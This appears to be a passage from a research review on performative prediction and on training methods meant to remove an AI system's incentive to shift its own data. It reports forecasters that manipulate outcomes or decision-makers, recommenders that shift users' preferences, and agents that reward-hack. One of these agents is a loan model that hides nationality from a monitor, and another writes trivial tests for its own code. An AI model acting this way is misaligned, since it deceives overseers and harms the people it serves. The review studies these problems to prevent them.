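1. Divide the range of one input into bands and assign each band a prediction, 0 or 1, whatever the model would have predicted.
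2. After a set number of cases, swap the predictions, and keep swapping them at regular intervals.
3. Within each interval, measure how much more or less common each class of case became between the first and last cases.
4. Test whether these changes differ between cases that the pattern predicted correctly and cases that it predicted wrongly.

Suppose a website alternates between allowing and blocking short posts, and users write more of whatever gets through. Short posts should become more common while they are allowed and less common after the website switches to blocking them. A holiday might also change the number of short posts, but its effect is unlikely to reverse each time the website switches.

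In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, CheckerBoard worked better when reactions were stronger and when the intervals were longer, which gave the reactions time to build up. With short intervals, it often missed weak reactions. When the predictions had no effect, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but the highest rates are well above the 1% implied by their significance threshold.

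CheckerBoard also needs enough people to receive arbitrary predictions. It detected less when Gower-Winter and colleagues let an ordinary model handle more of the cases. A website could probably tolerate arbitrary predictions when ordering posts, but a hospital could not assign diagnoses arbitrarily. The researchers tested the method only on artificial data and on three data sets with simulated reactions added, so its performance on a deployed system is unknown.

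## How can the incentive to shift the data be removed?

When a system benefits from changing its own data, its designers can pursue three aims. They can forbid the change, for example by requiring a news recommender to leave its readers' opinions unchanged. They can make the system indifferent, so that changing opinions brings it no reward. Or they can have it steer opinions well, which requires someone to decide which changes are good. People often confuse these aims, but they can require opposite behavior. Suppose a well-argued article would change a reader's mind. A recommender that must preserve opinions has to hide the article. An indifferent one shows it if the reader is likely to click, and one that steers opinions shows it only if its designers approve of the new opinion.

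Most proposals aim for indifference, meaning that the system has no incentive to shift the data, though it may still do so by accident. In their 2022 work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues call something manipulable if deliberate influence could easily harm it, and stable if side effects are unlikely to. A puzzle box is both, because it opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. Indifference is enough to protect something that is manipulable but stable. But if the articles a reader finds most interesting would also radicalize that reader, a recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone would still do so just by predicting clicks well.

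### When honest forecasts stop paying

A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers their expected score. Squared error is strictly proper if lower error counts as a higher score. The guarantee that honest reporting maximizes the expected score normally assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

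Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Chance of a run that follows | Expected squared loss |
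|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are honest in the sense that each matches the chance of a run after it is announced. But a forecaster gets the lowest loss by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in general. For each rule, there is a case where exactly one forecast is honest and another scores higher. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. As with the biased coin, a slight exaggeration can make the outcome easier to predict. Honesty is optimal only if the score happens not to change when the outcome probabilities move slightly in the direction the forecast pushes them.

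They also limit the damage. For the best-scoring forecast, the distance between the forecast and the probabilities that follow is at most

L_f × L_G / γ.

L_f is the most that the true probabilities move per unit change in the forecast, and L_G is the most that an honest forecaster's expected score changes per unit change in those probabilities. γ measures how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. For squared error and a yes-or-no question, the gap is at most L_f times the forecast's distance from 50%. With L_f = 0.2, a forecast of 80% is off by at most 6 percentage points. The best-scoring coin forecaster reaches this limit exactly. With five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average gap was 0.10, and a quarter of the forecasts had a gap of more than about 0.14.

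For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, but accuracy then matters much more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the gap below 0.7 percentage points when L_f is 0.5, Oesterheld and colleagues' rule has to make accuracy about 360 times as important near a probability of 67% as near 50%. They proved that the importance of accuracy varies exponentially under any rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

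Honesty also doesn't prevent steering. In the bank example, a forecaster limited to honest forecasts would avoid 60% because it has a higher loss than 10% or 90%. Those two have the same loss, so the forecaster's score would give it no reason to prefer the lower chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore discuss training methods, such as repeated retraining, that treat the latest outcome as fixed. These lead to honest forecasts without selecting among them by score, so which one the forecaster reaches depends on the starting point. For yes-or-no forecasts, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a model that includes audits and a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

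### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. Most of the time, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule. The expected reward for an answer o is

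P(erasure) × E[S(F, o) | erasure],

where F is the quantity in question and S is the scoring rule. Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't affect F there. The best answer is then the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

Suppose that the bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody reads the oracle's forecast, and that 1% of forecasts are erased before anyone reads them. If every published forecast were scored, announcing a certain run would have a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.135 for announcing 20%. If only the erased forecasts are scored, announcing a certain run has a loss of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for announcing 20%. The oracle therefore announces 20%, because causing a panic no longer lowers its loss.

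Leaving some forecasts unread has several drawbacks. One forecast in a hundred helps nobody, and collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about 100,000 questions. The published forecasts are also wrong, because they predict what would happen if nobody read them. By the bank formula, publishing a forecast of 20% lowers the chance of a run to 15.8%. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

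A warning should often predict what will happen if nobody reads it. A driver, for example, wants to know whether a crash will happen if nobody brakes. But learning to give such warnings requires real occasions when the driver gets no warning. Similarly, to learn whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to give it to patients even when nobody reads the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that if an oracle's answer is erased, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they will, and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

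*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the guarantee as a diagram in which the actual world no longer influences the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the system's planning model, so every real forecast can be read. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world without the forecast.

### Setting forecasters against each other

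A decision-maker could instead ask what would happen under each action and then choose one. If the forecast affects the world only through this choice, a forecast for a given action can't change that action's outcome. But the forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which action 1 succeeds 50% of the time and action 2 succeeds 25% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69. By claiming that action 1 succeeds only 20% of the time, the forecaster gets the decision-maker to take action 2, whose outcome is easier to predict, and expects a score of −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets the decision-maker reliably take the best action.

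Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Applied to the example, with two forecasters A and B, this gives:

| Reports | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
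| A gives action 1 a 20% chance, B is honest | 1 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both give action 1 a 20% chance | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives action 2 a 60% chance, B is honest | 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because doing so raises both forecasters' scores equally and the gains cancel. If both understate action 1, either can gain 0.22 by reporting honestly, so those reports are unstable. If one overstates action 2, the other gains by being honest about it. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. Any rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike must be zero-sum, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same incentive by accident.

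The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the method gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the decision-maker doesn't take. The list of actions also has to be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders. Hudson shows that repeatedly halving a long list preserves the incentives, so 1,000 detailed actions need about ten comparisons. But when a forecast is public, like the one about the bank run, thousands of readers react and no single decision-maker chooses the action.

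Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately accounted for each forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions fell after an initial rise, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum training, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. In a second test, competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed learned manipulation faster and more fully than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Competition between identical forecasts did no better than training that ignored this effect.

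### Removing credit for one kind of influence

Forecasting rules don't help with systems that act. For those systems, Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives. The designer picks a protected variable, such as a user's preferences, and estimates how it would develop under a default action. Training then scores each action as if the variable had followed that default course. Changing the variable earns the agent no extra reward, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

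The simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues is a race to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, and the short path earns 10 but is blocked by a person. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river anyway, it takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. The agent is indifferent to the person's position, so it does nothing to keep them out of the river.

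Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news recommender with three defaults for readers' preferences. They simulated a random recommender, applied a simple rule for how preferences drift, or froze preferences at their starting values. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without stopping it, and added less than 15% to training time. Readers' loyalty, which the objectives did not protect, changed as much as before. Context swapping is a limited version of the same idea.

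Outside a simulation, the method is much harder to apply. Designers have to know what causes what, measure preferences they can't observe directly, and decide which variables to protect. Beyond a single step, even perfect experiments can't measure the effect the method requires without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without a recommendation.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

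A penalty can discourage accidental shifts as well as deliberate ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They compare the predicted preferences with two "safe" baselines, the users' initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender's objective adds up how much users would value its selections under their current preferences and under each baseline.

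They tested this on simulated users whose reactions they knew exactly. The table shows total value over a run:

| Preferences used to judge the selections | Long-term recommender | Myopic recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement (first row) by about 30%. The gains in the other rows are unsurprising, since the penalized recommender was trained on those measures. In a harder test, the reactions had to be learned from data. A penalized recommender trained on the learned user model had a true total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved with perfect knowledge. The learned model correctly ranked it above an unpenalized recommender, but overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total at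 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36.

The method also needs a standard for legitimate change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight standards and find a fault in each:

| Preferences that judge the system | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
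| Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person started with | Can lock in old views |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving the natural course |
| Present ones, with all influence forbidden | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Present ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards some influence, such as clickbait |
| One set that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
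| All those the person could come to have, which must agree | Often permits only doing nothing |

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The first exposure counts as −100 and each later one as 100, so a system that maximizes his total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Judging by his initial preferences instead prevents this, but if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the system will keep him believing them.

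A system judged by someone's initial preferences can even be rewarded for changing that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, so a system that serves his initial ambition turns him into an unhappy poet. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome influence in a different story, so we can't identify the right standard from the mathematics alone. They class path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty as methods that rely on how preferences would have developed naturally. They still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage to help one another without a complete theory of changing preferences.

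### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic training removes much of the incentive to shape later data, although selection can bring that incentive back. This training also makes useful plans harder to learn. MONA, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is meant to restore the planning through an overseer. At each step, the agent's reward is the immediate reward plus the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Training optimizes each action only for that step's reward, with no credit for what happens afterwards.

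A causal diagram shows that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. MONA therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

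One of the tests involves self-induced shift because a language model writes the text that it will later read. The model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approves or rejects the loan using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

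In another experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and bad code. A model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code when Farquhar and colleagues checked it against separate tests.

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer judges each step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the loan model made from the rewritten text, the model again learned to encode nationality in that text. MONA can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. Myopia also doesn't remove the incentive for clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately, so the overseer has to anticipate that readers will lose trust.

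The same restriction also reduces performance. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who would not have approved the move could hardly have trained an agent to play it. MONA rules out both harmful and excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered this loss of performance too large for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

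Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. In this small grid game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
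| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. The last comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The learned overseer also depended on someone already knowing what the hack looked like, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary, because it combined a classifier trained to predict intended behavior with one trained to predict hacking.
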